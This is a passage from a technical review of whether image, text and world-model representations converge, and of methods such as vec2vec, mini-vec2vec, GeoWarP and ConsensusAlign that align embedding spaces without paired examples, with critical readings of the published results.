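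Shi and colleagues also question Gröger and colleagues' correction. When it recomputes the best score over all layers, the threshold comes from the layers with the highest chance score, even if the real match lies in other layers. On the LLaMA-1 models, this turned a trend of 0.68 with model size into one of −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from each model's features alone. When they compared fixed layers, either middle or final, the calibrated trend in CKA kept its sign. They therefore consider global convergence an open question, which seems fair, though a trend can keep its sign and still shrink. They also attribute the drop in larger pools at least partly to ten neighbours covering shorter distances there. Koepke and colleagues accept that mechanism, but their comparison within one modality suggests that it isn't the whole cause.

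Balestriero and LeCun make the strongest case for the original claim, with a theorem about joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). These networks learn to give similar vectors to the two inputs in each training pair, while an extra loss term stops them from giving every input the same vector. Suppose the world has a finite number of states, each picture or sentence determines its state, and the image and text networks receive pairs of states with the same frequencies. The two training problems are then the same once every input is replaced with its state. If this problem has a single best solution up to rotation, both networks will learn it, even though neither has seen the other's data.

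The solution is unique if the table of which states are paired has a clear gap between the patterns the network has room to represent and those it must leave out. If the two networks' pairs differ, the mismatch between their representations can grow with the difference between their tables, and it shrinks as the gap widens.

They advise training on two separate observations of one scene, such as two people's descriptions of it. Two crops of one photograph also share its lighting and camera angle, and a network that encodes these has less room for what a caption could match. A text network trained on separate descriptions needed 21.6 million samples to agree with DINOv2 as closely as a network trained on 900 million samples to predict the next word. The highest score among their text networks, the earlier 0.184, comes from the original test with 1,024 items, so it is weak evidence about the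 finer agreement that Koepke and colleagues looked for.

*Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) names in its title a case in which the guarantee is empty. If both members of every pair come from exactly the same state, the table of pairs has no break, and many solutions are equally good. Suppose there are four equally common states, and each network represents each state with one number. One network could assign −1, −1, 1, 1 and the other −1, 1, −1, 1. Both give paired inputs identical values and spread their values equally, so training favors neither. But the first groups state 1 with state 2, while the second groups it with state 3, and no rotation or reflection turns one into the other. The theorem therefore needs pairs that link different but related states, and two captions of one photograph may not provide them.

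### Networks that predict the results of actions

Balestriero and LeCun exclude world models, which are networks that predict what will follow an action. World models matter for goals because goals usually concern outcomes. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested whether world models converge. They froze several vision encoders and, on top of each, trained a six-layer predictor that takes the encoder's features and an action and predicts the features of the next frame. The encoders included four sizes of DINOv2, two other vision transformers (SigLIP and MAE), and a convolutional network (ResNet). The five simulated tasks included moving through a maze, pushing an object, and manipulating a rope.

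The reference was the predictor built on the smallest DINOv2 after ten passes through the training data, because it planned best. As training went on, agreement between each predictor's neighbourhoods and the reference's rose clearly for SigLIP and MAE in most tasks. It started high for the larger DINOv2 models and stayed low for the ResNet.

Li and colleagues found that the predictors did not inherit this agreement from their encoders. After one pass through the data, the predictors usually agreed with each other less than their encoders did. By the tenth pass, their agreement had often recovered, but the predictors had not generally become more like their encoders again. With training up to about 50 passes, agreement rose in some cases and fell or stalled in others, so more training doesn't steadily make these models more alike.

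These neighbour scores have two weaknesses. Frames from one recording resemble one another, so any reasonable encoder may list the same frames as neighbours. Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped data like this need shuffles that preserve the groups, but Li and colleagues used raw scores. The ResNet model was the worst planner in four of the five tasks, so it is hard to tell whether its design or its poor predictions caused its low scores. In the maze, though, it planned slightly better than the three larger DINOv2 models and agreed least with the reference, which suggests that design matters.

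Li and colleagues then trained small non-linear networks to connect the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, and measured how often the hybrid reached its goal. On their own, the DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE models succeeded in 100%, 100% and 88% of attempts in the maze, and in 90%, 86% and 56% in a task with a wall.

| Early layers | Late layers | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
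| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

Li and colleagues attribute the near-total failures to MAE's weakness in the wall task. This can't be the full explanation, since MAE alone succeeds in 56% of attempts and hybrids with MAE's late layers do almost as well. Either MAE's early layers lack information that the other models' late layers need, or the join fails to pass it on. The summary score also makes the successes look better than they are, because it divides a hybrid's success rate by the product of the two original rates, which is lower than either of them. In the wall task, DINOv2 joined to SigLIP scores 80% by this measure but succeeds only 72% as often as SigLIP alone.

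The planner in these experiments works like the one in LeWorldModel. Li and colleagues compared which states are neighbours, not how far apart they are, and they did not try using a goal written in one model's coordinates in another model. Their models all learned the same environments with the same actions. Their evidence is therefore about shared predictions under favourable conditions.

### What each matching method needs

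Methods that compare complete tables of distances, such as searching for the pairing with the smallest L(π) or fitting an orthogonal map, need the closest agreement between models. Relative representations also depend on geometry, because they describe each input by its exact similarity to anchors, most of which are far away. Two vision models, or two language models, may agree closely enough for such methods. Between vision and language models, distance rankings correlated at only about 0.55 even with long captions, so a distance-based search has a much weaker signal to find.

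Affine maps fitted on paired examples are less demanding because they don't require distances between points to be the same in both spaces. However, the pairs supply information that structure-only matching would have to recover from the shapes of the spaces.

A method that uses only links between neighbours could tolerate changes in distance, and results from You and colleagues favour it over one that needs exact distances. But in a pool of a thousand items, image and text models share barely more than one neighbour in ten, and in a pool of millions they share almost none. Such a method could therefore pair items reliably only if they were few and well separated.

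Coarse groups are the most stable structure that models share. A method that matches categories, such as birds with birds and trucks with trucks, relies on the agreement that remained in the larger pools, and some matching without examples succeeds at this level. Matching categories would not distinguish a particular photograph of a bird from its neighbours.

Calibration can't show that any of these methods will succeed. It compares the true pairing with a few hundred random ones, but a matching program must find a pairing that beats every alternative, including a near-symmetry that scores almost as well.

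How closely two models must match also depends on the goal. If the goal is to reach any state in a broad category, the models need only group states in the same way. For a planner that minimises the distance to a target, the distances must match too. Suppose states P and Q are the target's two nearest neighbours in both models, at distances 1.0 and 1.2 in the first and 1.2 and 1.0 in the second. The planner would prefer P in the first model and Q in the second, even though the models agree on the target's neighbours.

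## vec2vec: translating text embeddings without paired examples

Two text models' representations are far more alike than those of an image model and a language model, so text is a natural place to try matching without paired examples. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector so that a search engine can compare passages by meaning. Their program, vec2vec, takes the vector one model gives a passage and produces a vector close to the one a second model would give it. It trains on vectors from both models, but never on both models' vectors for the same passage.

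The vec2vec paper considers someone who holds a database of vectors from an unknown model. This person can't run that model and knows only that the vectors came from, say, English text, but can run a second model on any text. Ordinary matching programs are of little use here because they pick each vector's partner from a list of candidates, and nobody has the second model's vectors for the hidden passages, so vec2vec has to generate them.

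### A stronger hypothesis

Huh and colleagues had suggested that convergence might allow translation without paired data. Jha and colleagues develop this into a "strong" platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that networks with the same training objective and modality, but different data and architectures, converge on a universal space, and that a program can learn to translate between any two of them without paired examples.

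This claim is stronger because two spaces can have exactly the same shape without that shape determining which points correspond. For example, two copies of an evenly spaced colour wheel can be lined up in many ways. The claim is also narrower, since the original hypothesis covered images and text together. It is hard to refute by experiment because a better program might succeed where vec2vec fails, so Jha and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what translation can achieve.

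### Adapters and a shared core

vec2vec gives each model two small networks, an input adapter and an output adapter, and puts one shared core T between them. If x is a vector from model A and y is a vector from model B, the translations in the two directions are

F(x) = out_B( T( in_A(x) ) )

G(y) = out_A( T( in_B(y) ) )

The same parts can also send a vector back to the space it came from:

R_A(x) = out_A( T( in_A(x) ) )

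R_B(y) = out_B( T( in_B(y) ) )

All of these parts are non-linear, so F can bend and fold a space in ways that an orthogonal map can't. The training therefore has to rule out many wrong translations. Jha and colleagues trained new adapters and a new core for each pair of models, so each pair has its own "universal" space.

### Four training pressures

Suppose both models have read recipes, match reports and court rulings, which are equally common. In both models the similarity is 0.5 between recipes and match reports, 0.3 between match reports and rulings, and 0.2 between recipes and rulings. There are six ways to pair the three kinds of text in A with the three in B, and only one is right.

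The adversarial pressure makes the translated vectors look, as a collection, like genuine ones. A second network, the discriminator D, learns to tell B's real vectors from translated ones, while F learns to fool it. In the standard form of this contest, F tries to minimise and D tries to maximise

average of log D(y) + average of log(1 − D(F(x)))

where D's output is its estimate of the probability that a vector is genuine. vec2vec has one discriminator for each model's space and two more for the vectors that leave the core. This pressure alone can't find the right pairing. If F turned every recipe into a match report, every match report into a ruling and every ruling into a recipe, each kind would still make up a third of the output, and the discriminator would have nothing to object to.

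Reconstruction asks that a vector survive a trip through the core and back to its own space:

average of ‖R_A(x) − x‖² + average of ‖R_B(y) − y‖²

This stops the core from discarding what distinguishes one recipe from another. It doesn't determine which of B's vectors should correspond to the recipe, because the final output is never in B's space.

Cycle consistency asks the same of a trip through the other model:

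average of ‖G(F(x)) − x‖² + average of ‖F(G(y)) − y‖²

It penalises a translation that merges different passages, because G could not then separate them. The wrong translation in the example also passes this test if G reverses it, turning match reports back into recipes and so on.

Only the preservation of pairwise similarities, which Jha and colleagues call vector space preservation, rejects it. For a batch of vectors, this loss is the average over all i and j of

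(x_i · x_j − F(x_i) · F(x_j))²

plus the same expression for G. The wrong translation sends recipes and match reports, whose similarity is 0.5, to match reports and rulings, whose similarity is 0.3. Each of the four other wrong pairings also changes at least one similarity. If rulings had been equally similar to recipes and to match reports, however, swapping those two would have passed all four tests. A later section deals with such symmetries.

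Jha and colleagues print a different formula for this last loss than the one above. Theirs compares the similarities within one batch, entry by entry, with those within the translation of the other batch. The two batches hold different passages, so the corresponding entries are unrelated. This is probably a notation error, because only the version above can be used in training without pairs.

### Results on passages, tweets and medical records

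Jha and colleagues used five models that each produce 768 numbers per passage. GTE, E5 and Stella derive from an earlier language model, BERT, while GTR derives from T5 and Granite from RoBERTa. For each pair of models, they drew two non-overlapping sets of a million short passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. Each model encoded one set.

They then tested the translations on new passages, measuring top-1 accuracy, which is how often a translated vector is closer to its true counterpart than to any other candidate. With 8,192 candidates, guessing would succeed about once in 8,000 tries. The five models give 20 directions of translation, six of them between models derived from BERT. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in each group.

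| Test texts | vec2vec, related models | Vectors left unchanged, related models | vec2vec, unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 passages from Natural Questions | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.82–1.00 |
| 800 tweets | 0.91–1.00 | 0.89–1.00 | 0.53–1.00 |
| 8,192 medical records | 0.46–1.00 | 0.59–1.00 | 0.01–0.60 |

The middle column shows that the related models need no translation for this test. Their vectors already share enough of a coordinate system, presumably inherited from BERT, that a passage's vector in one model usually lies closest to its own vector in the other. The evidence for vec2vec is in the last column, because leaving the vectors unchanged scored 0.00 for every unrelated pair. In 14 directions between unrelated models, vec2vec found a largely correct correspondence from two sets of unpaired vectors. It also worked between GTE and Qwen, which has 37 times as many parameters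 and more than three times as many dimensions, with accuracies of 0.92 and 0.88 among 1,024 candidates.

The translators were trained only on Natural Questions, so the tweets and medical records tested them on unfamiliar text. They did well on tweets, scoring 0.8 or more in every direction except GTR to E5. On medical records, 11 of the 14 directions between unrelated models scored 0.27 or lower, and the two directions between GTR and E5 scored 0.01. Even those two were better than chance, with the correct record ranking on average about 1,000th or 1,400th out of 8,192. Between related models, vec2vec was sometimes worse than using the untranslated vectors. From GTE to E5, it identified 54% of the records, compared with 98% without translation.

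Jha and colleagues also tested whether translated vectors lie near the right concepts. They encoded a list of topics with the second model and checked which were closest to each translated vector. On tweets, the closest of 19 topics was correct 24–38% of the time, about the same as with the second model's own vectors (24–34%). On medical records, they counted a success if any of the ten closest disease descriptions was correct. Translations between unrelated models succeeded 9–36% of the time, compared with 76–100% for a model's own vectors. A label or goal defined by closeness to a concept would therefore have worked about as well on translated tweets as on the second model's own vectors, but much worse on translated records.

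The vec2vec paper puts the most emphasis on its privacy finding, which is that a thief who has only a database of vectors can recover part of the content. For some pairs of models, an existing tool rebuilt text that revealed information about as many as 80% of 50 test emails.

The weakest results involved CLIP, although all the inputs in this test were text passages. Accuracy was 0.72 when translating from CLIP to Granite and 0.35 in the reverse direction. Between CLIP and GTE it was 0.00 in both directions, and between CLIP and E5 it was 0.01. For the GTE and E5 pairs, the correct passage ranked between about 1,700th and 3,200th on average, compared with about 4,100th by chance.

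### High similarity without a correct match

Average cosine similarity doesn't reveal these failures, as a few results from the same experiments show:

| Direction | Method | Average cosine | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTE | vec2vec | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Granite to GTE | optimal transport | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| CLIP to GTE | vec2vec | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| GTE to GTR | vec2vec | 0.75 | 0.91 |

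Optimal transport methods spread each vector's weight over the candidates in the other space to minimise the total mismatch. Jha and colleagues made the task easier by supplying both models' vectors for the same passages, so each vector's true match was always among the candidates. They tried several solvers and kept the one that ranked the true match highest. Between unrelated models, accuracy was still 0.00 in every direction, even though the average cosine reached 0.85.

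The main reason is that embedding models tend to place all their vectors on one side of the space, so the vectors share a large common component. If every vector has length 1 and their average has length m, then the average's cosine with the vectors is, on average, exactly m. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) puts the common component at roughly 30–70% of a vector's length in these models. A program that answered every query with the average vector could therefore score a mean cosine of up to about 0.7 without identifying any matches. The optimal-transport methods output a weighted average of candidates, so their output moves towards that average vector whenever they can't distinguish the right candidate from the others.

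Subtracting the average vector first, as Dar does, removes this source of false reassurance, but accuracy on known pairs remains the more reliable test.

### Training runs that fail

vec2vec needs a lot of data. Jha and colleagues retrained the GTE-to-GTR translator with fewer GTE vectors while keeping a million from GTR:

| GTE vectors | Average cosine | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
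| 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 100,000 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 500,000 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

John Morris, vec2vec's fourth and last author, was more optimistic in a Hacker News thread on *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, writing as jxmorris12 that a few thousand vectors would be enough. The measured threshold is somewhere between 10,000 and 50,000.

Even with enough data, the result depends heavily on the random starting weights. Adversarial training is unstable because each network's updates change the problem the other is being trained to solve. Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators from different starting weights for a related pair of models and 15 for an unrelated pair, each for ten passes through the data. For the related pair, 14 runs reached an accuracy of at least 0.80, and the other reached 0.72. Only three runs for the unrelated pair reached 0.80.

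This makes it important to know how they chose the runs behind the main results. They say they selected the best of several initialisations but don't define "best". At that point they refer the reader to the experiment with 15 initialisations, which counts successes by top-1 accuracy, and computing that requires the true pairs. If they chose the main runs in the same way, the training used no pairs but the selection did, and someone with only the unlabelled database could not have made the same choice. They may instead have compared the runs' training losses, which need no pairs, but nothing in the paper shows that those losses separate good runs from bad ones. With a success rate of one in five, someone without pairs would end up on average with four failed translators for every good one and no established way to identify the good one.

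The choice of settings raises the same problem. In the GTE-to-GTR direction, Jha and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured what was left:

| Variant | Average cosine | Top-1 accuracy | Average rank of the true match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.75 | 0.91 | 3 |
| No preservation of similarities | 0.58 | 0.00 | 4,197 |
| No cycle consistency | 0.50 | 0.00 | 3,941 |
| No discriminators at the core | 0.49 | 0.00 | 3,897 |
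| No preservation of similarities or cycle consistency | 0.47 | 0.00 | 3,365 |
| No tuning of settings | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4,012 |

Every variant did about as badly as guessing, which would give an average rank of about 4,100. The last row shows that leaving settings untuned, such as the weights on the four pressures, is enough to ruin the translation. Tuning them requires some measure of success, and Jha and colleagues don't say whether theirs used paired examples.

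They conclude that every component appears to be critical, and the toy example with three kinds of text gives a reason to expect this. But the table is weaker evidence than it looks, mainly because the complete method also fails in most runs. They also never removed the reconstruction loss or the discriminators on the translated vectors. By their account they trained 25 models in full, which is just enough for one run of each pair and variant that they report. If each variant had one run with a one-in-five chance of success, and the missing component made no difference, all five variants would still fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Removing two losses also gave a better rank than removing either one, which suggests that a good part of the variation between rows is luck. Several runs of each variant would show whether the removed components matter.

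### A linear alternative

Dar's mini-vec2vec drops adversarial training and assumes that an orthogonal map is nearly enough. This assumption follows from the hypothesis, because if the distances between passages are the same in both models, the map between them must preserve distances. The method subtracts each model's average vector, rescales every vector to length 1, and then proceeds in three stages.

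The first stage finds landmarks. A standard algorithm groups each model's vectors into 20 clusters, and the program computes the table of similarities between the 20 cluster centres in each space. It then looks for the pairing π of the centres that maximises

Σ S_A(i, j) × S_B(π(i), π(j))

where S_A and S_B are the two tables and the sum runs over all i and j. Reordering a table doesn't change the sum of its squared entries, so the pairing that maximises this sum also minimises the squared difference between the tables, the quantity L(π) from the first section. There are more than two quintillion ways to pair 20 centres, and the program searches them with an approximate method from 30 starting points and keeps the pairing with the highest score. This choice needs no true pairs.

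Matching clusters makes the search manageable and relies on the coarse groups that models share most reliably. No passage appears in both sets, but both contain passages about topics such as football or chemistry, so similar clusters should appear in each. Some pairings will still be wrong, so Dar repeats the clustering and matching 30 times and uses all the matched centres together as anchors. Each passage is then described by its similarity to 600 centres. These descriptions are relative representations whose anchors the program finds automatically.

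In the second stage, the program uses these descriptions to find the 50 passages in B's set that most resemble each passage in A's set. It averages their vectors in B to make an artificial partner for that passage, then solves the Procrustes problem to find the best orthogonal map W. Averaging makes sense because B's set doesn't contain the passage itself, so no single neighbour is its true partner.

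The third stage improves W. The program moves a sample of A's vectors into B's space with the current map, finds their 50 nearest neighbours there, and fits a new map to the averages. The next map is halfway between the old one and the new one:

W ← 0.5 W + 0.5 W_new

It repeats this step up to 100 times and finishes with one correction based on 500 clusters. The average of two orthogonal maps isn't quite orthogonal, so the final W may differ slightly from a pure rotation or reflection.

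Dar tested all 20 directions among the same five models, with about 26,000 passages per model instead of a million. The comparison uses the published figures for vec2vec rather than rerunning it.

| | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of map | Non-linear adapters and a shared core | One nearly orthogonal matrix |
| Passages for each model | 1,000,000 | About 26,000 |
| Time for one run | 1–7 days on a graphics processor | Under 10 minutes on an ordinary processor |
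| Top-1 accuracy | 0.82–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Runs behind each result | The best of several | The average of three |

The three runs for each direction gave almost identical accuracies. Between E5 and GTR, mini-vec2vec scored 0.96 and 0.98 in the two directions, compared with vec2vec's 0.82 and 0.84. Its average cosines were lower than vec2vec's, at 0.49–0.71, although it identified more passages. Dar attributes the lower cosines to removing the average vector, which had been inflating them.

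The method often produced a poor map between GTR and GTE with 20 clusters, so Dar raised the number to 30 for that pair. Occasional mild failures remained in the direction from GTR to GTE, with an accuracy of about 0.90 and an average rank of 5–10. Dar describes the failures in terms of accuracy and rank, which can only be measured with true pairs, so the change to 30 clusters may have relied on information that a real user would lack. The score for matching cluster centres might have identified the bad runs without true pairs, but Dar doesn't report whether it did.

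vec2vec's flexible networks could have translated between spaces of quite different shapes. If a single matrix does as well or better, the centred spaces of these five models must already be close to rotated copies of one another, at least for passages like those in Natural Questions.

### Independent tests

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, reran both methods on the same five models, with 250,000 passages per model. They averaged five runs for each of ten translation directions, which removes the advantage of picking the best run. They measured FOSCTTM, the fraction of candidates that lie closer to the translated vector than the true match does. It is 0 for a perfect translation and 0.5 for guessing.

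vec2vec averaged 0.41, which puts the true match at about 3,350th out of 8,192. Five of the ten directions were at or near 0.5, and the best, from Stella to GTE, was 0.14. mini-vec2vec averaged 0.0003. Schnaus and colleagues' own method, a relative of mini-vec2vec that they designed mainly for matching images with text, did slightly better still.

If most runs fail and the published figures come from the best ones, that would explain only part of vec2vec's poor average. Jha and colleagues found training stable for the related models Stella, GTE and E5, yet the three directions between these models that Schnaus and colleagues tested scored 0.14, 0.29 and 0.31. The smaller training sets seem unlikely to account for these low scores, because 100,000 vectors on one side had been enough for an accuracy of 0.85, although the other side then had a million. Some other difference in training probably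 contributed. The rerun is good evidence that vec2vec is hard to reproduce, but weaker evidence about how often it fails when Jha and colleagues train it themselves.

The rerun also found the weakness Dar had reported. From GTR to GTE, mini-vec2vec's average rank was 20.6, with a standard deviation of 36.5 over the five runs, compared with close to 1 in almost every other direction. Schnaus and colleagues point out that such variation matters more without pairs, because there is no signal for selecting the good run.

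They traced the problem to the matching of cluster centres. For the initial map between GTR and GTE, before any refinement, mini-vec2vec's search method gave a FOSCTTM of 0.07–0.08, while a stronger search method applied to the same kind of clusters gave 0.000. So for these two models, the correct pairing of clusters had the best score, but the weaker method sometimes failed to find it. More computing power can fix that kind of failure, but it can't help when a wrong pairing scores as well as the right one.

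*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) extends the strong hypothesis to people. Its method learns a separate embedding for each person from brain scans taken while they looked at photographs, then translates between people's embeddings with rotations found without paired scans. Schnaus and colleagues repeated the test on eight people and found an average FOSCTTM of 0.035. They reported the average of all runs, not the best run as the original benchmark had, because nobody can pick the best run without pairs.

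### What the two models had in common

Some readers in the Hacker News thread thought vec2vec was less novel than claimed. Researchers had been matching word vectors across languages without a dictionary since about 2016, and one commenter asked why Jha and colleagues had not compared vec2vec with VecMap, a well-known program that does this. Morris replied that the optimal-transport baselines partly covered such methods and that many of the older ones need a starting dictionary. Another commenter added that matching words is easier because most words in one language have a counterpart in the other, whereas vec2vec's two sets of text share no passages.

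Schnaus and colleagues partly answered the question by testing two starting guesses from the word-matching literature, including VecMap's, on GTR and GTE. Both scored about 0.50, which is chance. The researchers left out the refinement steps that those programs normally use, but refinement has little to improve when it starts from a random map.

Another commenter worried that shared training data explains the agreement, since all capable language models learn from much the same online text. The experiments can't rule this out. Morris limited the claim to models that are large enough and well enough trained on the internet, and guessed that data about RNA, for example, would be "something very different altogether".

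The two sets of training passages also both came from Natural Questions, so the two models saw the same topics in the same proportions. Someone who had stolen a database of vectors from a hospital's records would have to guess what mixture of text to feed the second model. If the guess was wrong, the adversarial loss would still push the translation to make the proportions agree, and could do so by pairing the wrong topics, much as the reversed frequencies on the three-state line selected the wrong end. Jha and colleagues tested trained translators on unfamiliar text, but they did not train one on two collections with different mixtures of topics.

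## Matching image and text models without paired examples

The five text models that mini-vec2vec aligned had representations that were nearly rotated copies of one another, whereas image and text models share mostly broad categories. The first successful attempts to align image and text models without paired examples matched whole categories, a few at a time.

### Ten categories, then forty

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, represented each category by one point in each model. For "cat", they averaged an image model's vectors for many photographs of cats, and did the same with a language model's vectors for several phrases containing the word. With ten categories, each model has a 10-by-10 table of distances between these points. Their method, Blind Match, searches for the reordering of one table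 that brings it closest to the other, which amounts to minimising L(π) from the first section.

Matching by structure alone is much harder than an ordinary assignment problem, such as giving workers jobs, where each match can be scored separately and fast algorithms find the best set. Whether a point is a good partner for "cat" depends on which points are matched to "dog" and "airplane". Every term in the sum involves two matches at once, so this is called a quadratic assignment problem, and no known algorithm solves all such problems efficiently. A computer can check the roughly 3.6 million ways to match ten categories one by one, but forty categories can be matched in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways, which is far too many to check.

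An ordering with close to the lowest possible mismatch can still match most categories incorrectly. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, random orderings had an average mismatch of 1.81 and the best possible ordering had 0.32. One fast approximate solver reached 0.55 but matched only 38% of the categories correctly. Another reached a slightly lower mismatch, 0.53, but matched only 18.5%.

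Blind Match therefore uses a solver that keeps the best ordering found so far and computes a lower bound on the score of any ordering, where lower scores are better. It raises the bound step by step by moving value from the terms that involve two matches into a constant. If the best ordering's score reaches the bound, that ordering is optimal. The solver proved its answers optimal for up to 40 categories. Its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of categories, so doubling the number takes about 32 times as long. At 100 categories, a wide gap remained between the bound and the best ordering's score.

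The best-fitting ordering isn't always the right one. With ten categories, the researchers could try every ordering. When they paired DINOv2, the image model that matched best on average, with one common language model, the best-fitting ordering placed 80% of the CIFAR-10 categories correctly. For larger tests, they searched collections of 100 categories for the subsets on which the two models' tables agreed most. Accuracy was often high for subsets of fewer than 40 categories and fell for larger ones. The tests show that some sets of a few dozen categories can be matched without paired examples. But the researchers needed the true pairing to find those sets, so the tests give little evidence about a set that somebody else has picked.

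Averaging the photographs of each category also requires them to be labelled. In a final test without labels, Blind Match sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten clusters and matched the cluster centres to the ten category names. With the best pair of models, 51% of the photographs received the right name, compared with 10% for guessing.

### From categories to a rotation

Blind Match could not handle tens of thousands of separate photographs and captions. GeoWarP, which comes from the larger team of Schnaus and colleagues who reran vec2vec, looks for a single orthogonal map W from the image space into the text space. After centring the vectors and scaling them to length 1, it tries to maximise

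average of (W x_i) · y_π(i)

where x_i is an image's vector, π assigns each image a different text, and y_π(i) is that text's vector. Where the two spaces differ in size, W is as close to a rotation as the sizes allow.

GeoWarP alternates between two steps. With the matches π fixed, it finds the best W directly using Procrustes. With W fixed, it scores every image against every text and chooses the matches by solving a standard assignment problem. This only works from a good starting point, because each step builds on the errors of the one before. Matching every image equally to every text gives no information about W, because the centred vectors average to zero.

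GeoWarP gets its starting point from matched clusters, as mini-vec2vec does, but uses a stronger solver. It pairs 30 clusters of images with 30 clusters of texts, from samples of 10,000 each, so that their centres have the highest CKA. It repeats this 30 times with fresh samples, which yields 900 matched pairs of centres, and then scores any image x against any text y by

score(x, y) = Σ (x · a_c)(y · b_c)

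where a_c and b_c are a matched pair of centres and the sum runs over all such pairs. The score is high when the text resembles the partners of the centres that the image resembles. The best one-to-one matches under this score give the first W. GeoWarP then runs 100 rounds of matching and refitting, each on a new batch of 10,000 images and 10,000 texts. No image's own caption is among the texts, so the most it can do for a photograph of a bus is to match it with a caption about some other bus.

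For one pair of models, the starting point alone gave a FOSCTTM of 0.076, and the 100 rounds reduced it to 0.020. The two word-matching starting guesses that had scored at chance between GTR and GTE gave 0.27 and 0.47 here.

Schnaus and colleagues tested GeoWarP on seven image models and three text models, using COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. They measured FOSCTTM, the fraction of candidates ranked ahead of the right match. Over the 21 pairs of models, GeoWarP averaged 0.154 and mini-vec2vec 0.223, while vec2vec was generally close to chance. With 40,504 candidate captions, GeoWarP ranked about 6,200 ahead of the right one on average. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, scored 0.0006, or about 24 captions.

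A map this rough can still classify some photographs correctly. Schnaus and colleagues moved each photograph's vector into the text space and picked the nearest category name. Averaged over the pairs of models, this gave the right name for 47.4% of CIFAR-10 photographs. On two collections with 100 categories, the right name was among the nearest five for 30.1% and 26.5% of photographs, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a pair of models for which Blind Match's classifier had scored 37.3% on CIFAR-10, GeoWarP scored 69.1%, although it had learned its map from COCO rather than the test photographs. GeoWarP also worked when the images came from COCO and the texts from a separate collection of paragraph-long descriptions, with an average FOSCTTM of 0.236. Most of the drop in performance came from one of the three text models, which handles long descriptions badly.

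GeoWarP matched two models better when their kernels were more similar. Across the image and text models and four collections of captions, CKA explained 73% of the variation in FOSCTTM, and the mutual nearest-neighbour score explained 40%. A single rotation has to fit the whole cloud at once, so it depends on the broad layout that CKA mainly measures. In the calibrated tests, by contrast, local agreement grew with model size and the trend in CKA mostly disappeared. The link between kernel similarity and matching also held across 14 pairs of data types from other fields, such as two kinds of measurement on the same cells. Matching was close to chance for six of those pairs, including galaxy images with galaxy spectra, and all six had a CKA of 0.25 or less. A high CKA did not guarantee a good match. Gene activity and surface proteins in single cells had a CKA of 0.96 but an average FOSCTTM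 of 0.225, with large differences between runs.

Computing CKA requires the true pairs, however, and Schnaus and colleagues say that predicting success from unpaired data remains an open problem.

### Pooling many models of each kind

The results behind the 0.154 average vary widely between models. *From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reran GeoWarP on the same 21 pairs with five random seeds each. It counted a run as a failure if its FOSCTTM was above 0.05, which means more than about 2,000 captions ranked ahead of the right one. Of the 105 runs, 68 failed. The average for a pair ranged from 0.014 to 0.447, and the worst results all involved the same image model, iBOT-B.

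The ConsensusAlign method uses paired data that is easy to produce. Anyone can run seven image models on the same photographs and three text models on the same captions. This gives exact matches between the image models' representations, and between the text models' representations, without anyone having to pair a photograph with a caption.

For each photograph, the program joins the seven image models' vectors end to end and compresses the result to the 768 directions that vary most. It does the same for the texts. Then it runs GeoWarP's search once, between the two pooled spaces, to get a map C. Finally it fits an orthogonal map from each model into its own pool, which is a Procrustes problem with known pairs and takes seconds. If Q is an image model's map into the image pool and R is a text model's map into the text pool, the map between the two models is

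W = Q C Rᵀ

when each vector is written as a row and the maps apply from left to right. One search serves all 21 pairs, and it took 36 minutes, about as long as GeoWarP takes for one pair.

Pooling changes the search because the kernel of the joined vectors is the average of the members' kernels. Averaging dilutes what is peculiar to one model and keeps the arrangement that the models share. Suppose two image models' kernels have the same overall size, each has a CKA of 0.6 with a text model's kernel, and their CKA with each other is 0.62. Their average then has a CKA with the text model's kernel of 0.6 × 2 / √(2 + 2 × 0.62), or about 0.67. There would be no gain if the two image models had a CKA of 1 with each other. On COCO, the two pooled spaces had a CKA of 0.73, while the 21 separate pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.68.

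The table gives averages over the 105 runs. The last row is a reference that uses 41,391 true pairs. The last column gives average accuracy on ten classification tests, which cover 12 of the 21 pairs.

| Method | Failed runs | Mean FOSCTTM | Captions ahead of the right one, of 40,504 | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 105 | 0.4782 | 19,400 | 3.2% |
| mini-vec2vec | 102 | 0.2304 | 9,300 | 6.2% |
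| GeoWarP | 68 | 0.1457 | 5,900 | 10.9% |
| ConsensusAlign | 0 | 0.0099 | 400 | 19.6% |
| Orthogonal map from true pairs | 0 | 0.0036 | 150 | 24.7% |

ConsensusAlign's worst run had a FOSCTTM of 0.026. For iBOT-B and the text model MPNet, the average fell from 0.447 to 0.020. GeoWarP did not get that low on these two models even with 1,000 true pairs. Pooling still needs a good search, since mini-vec2vec failed in 94 of 105 runs on the same pooled spaces.

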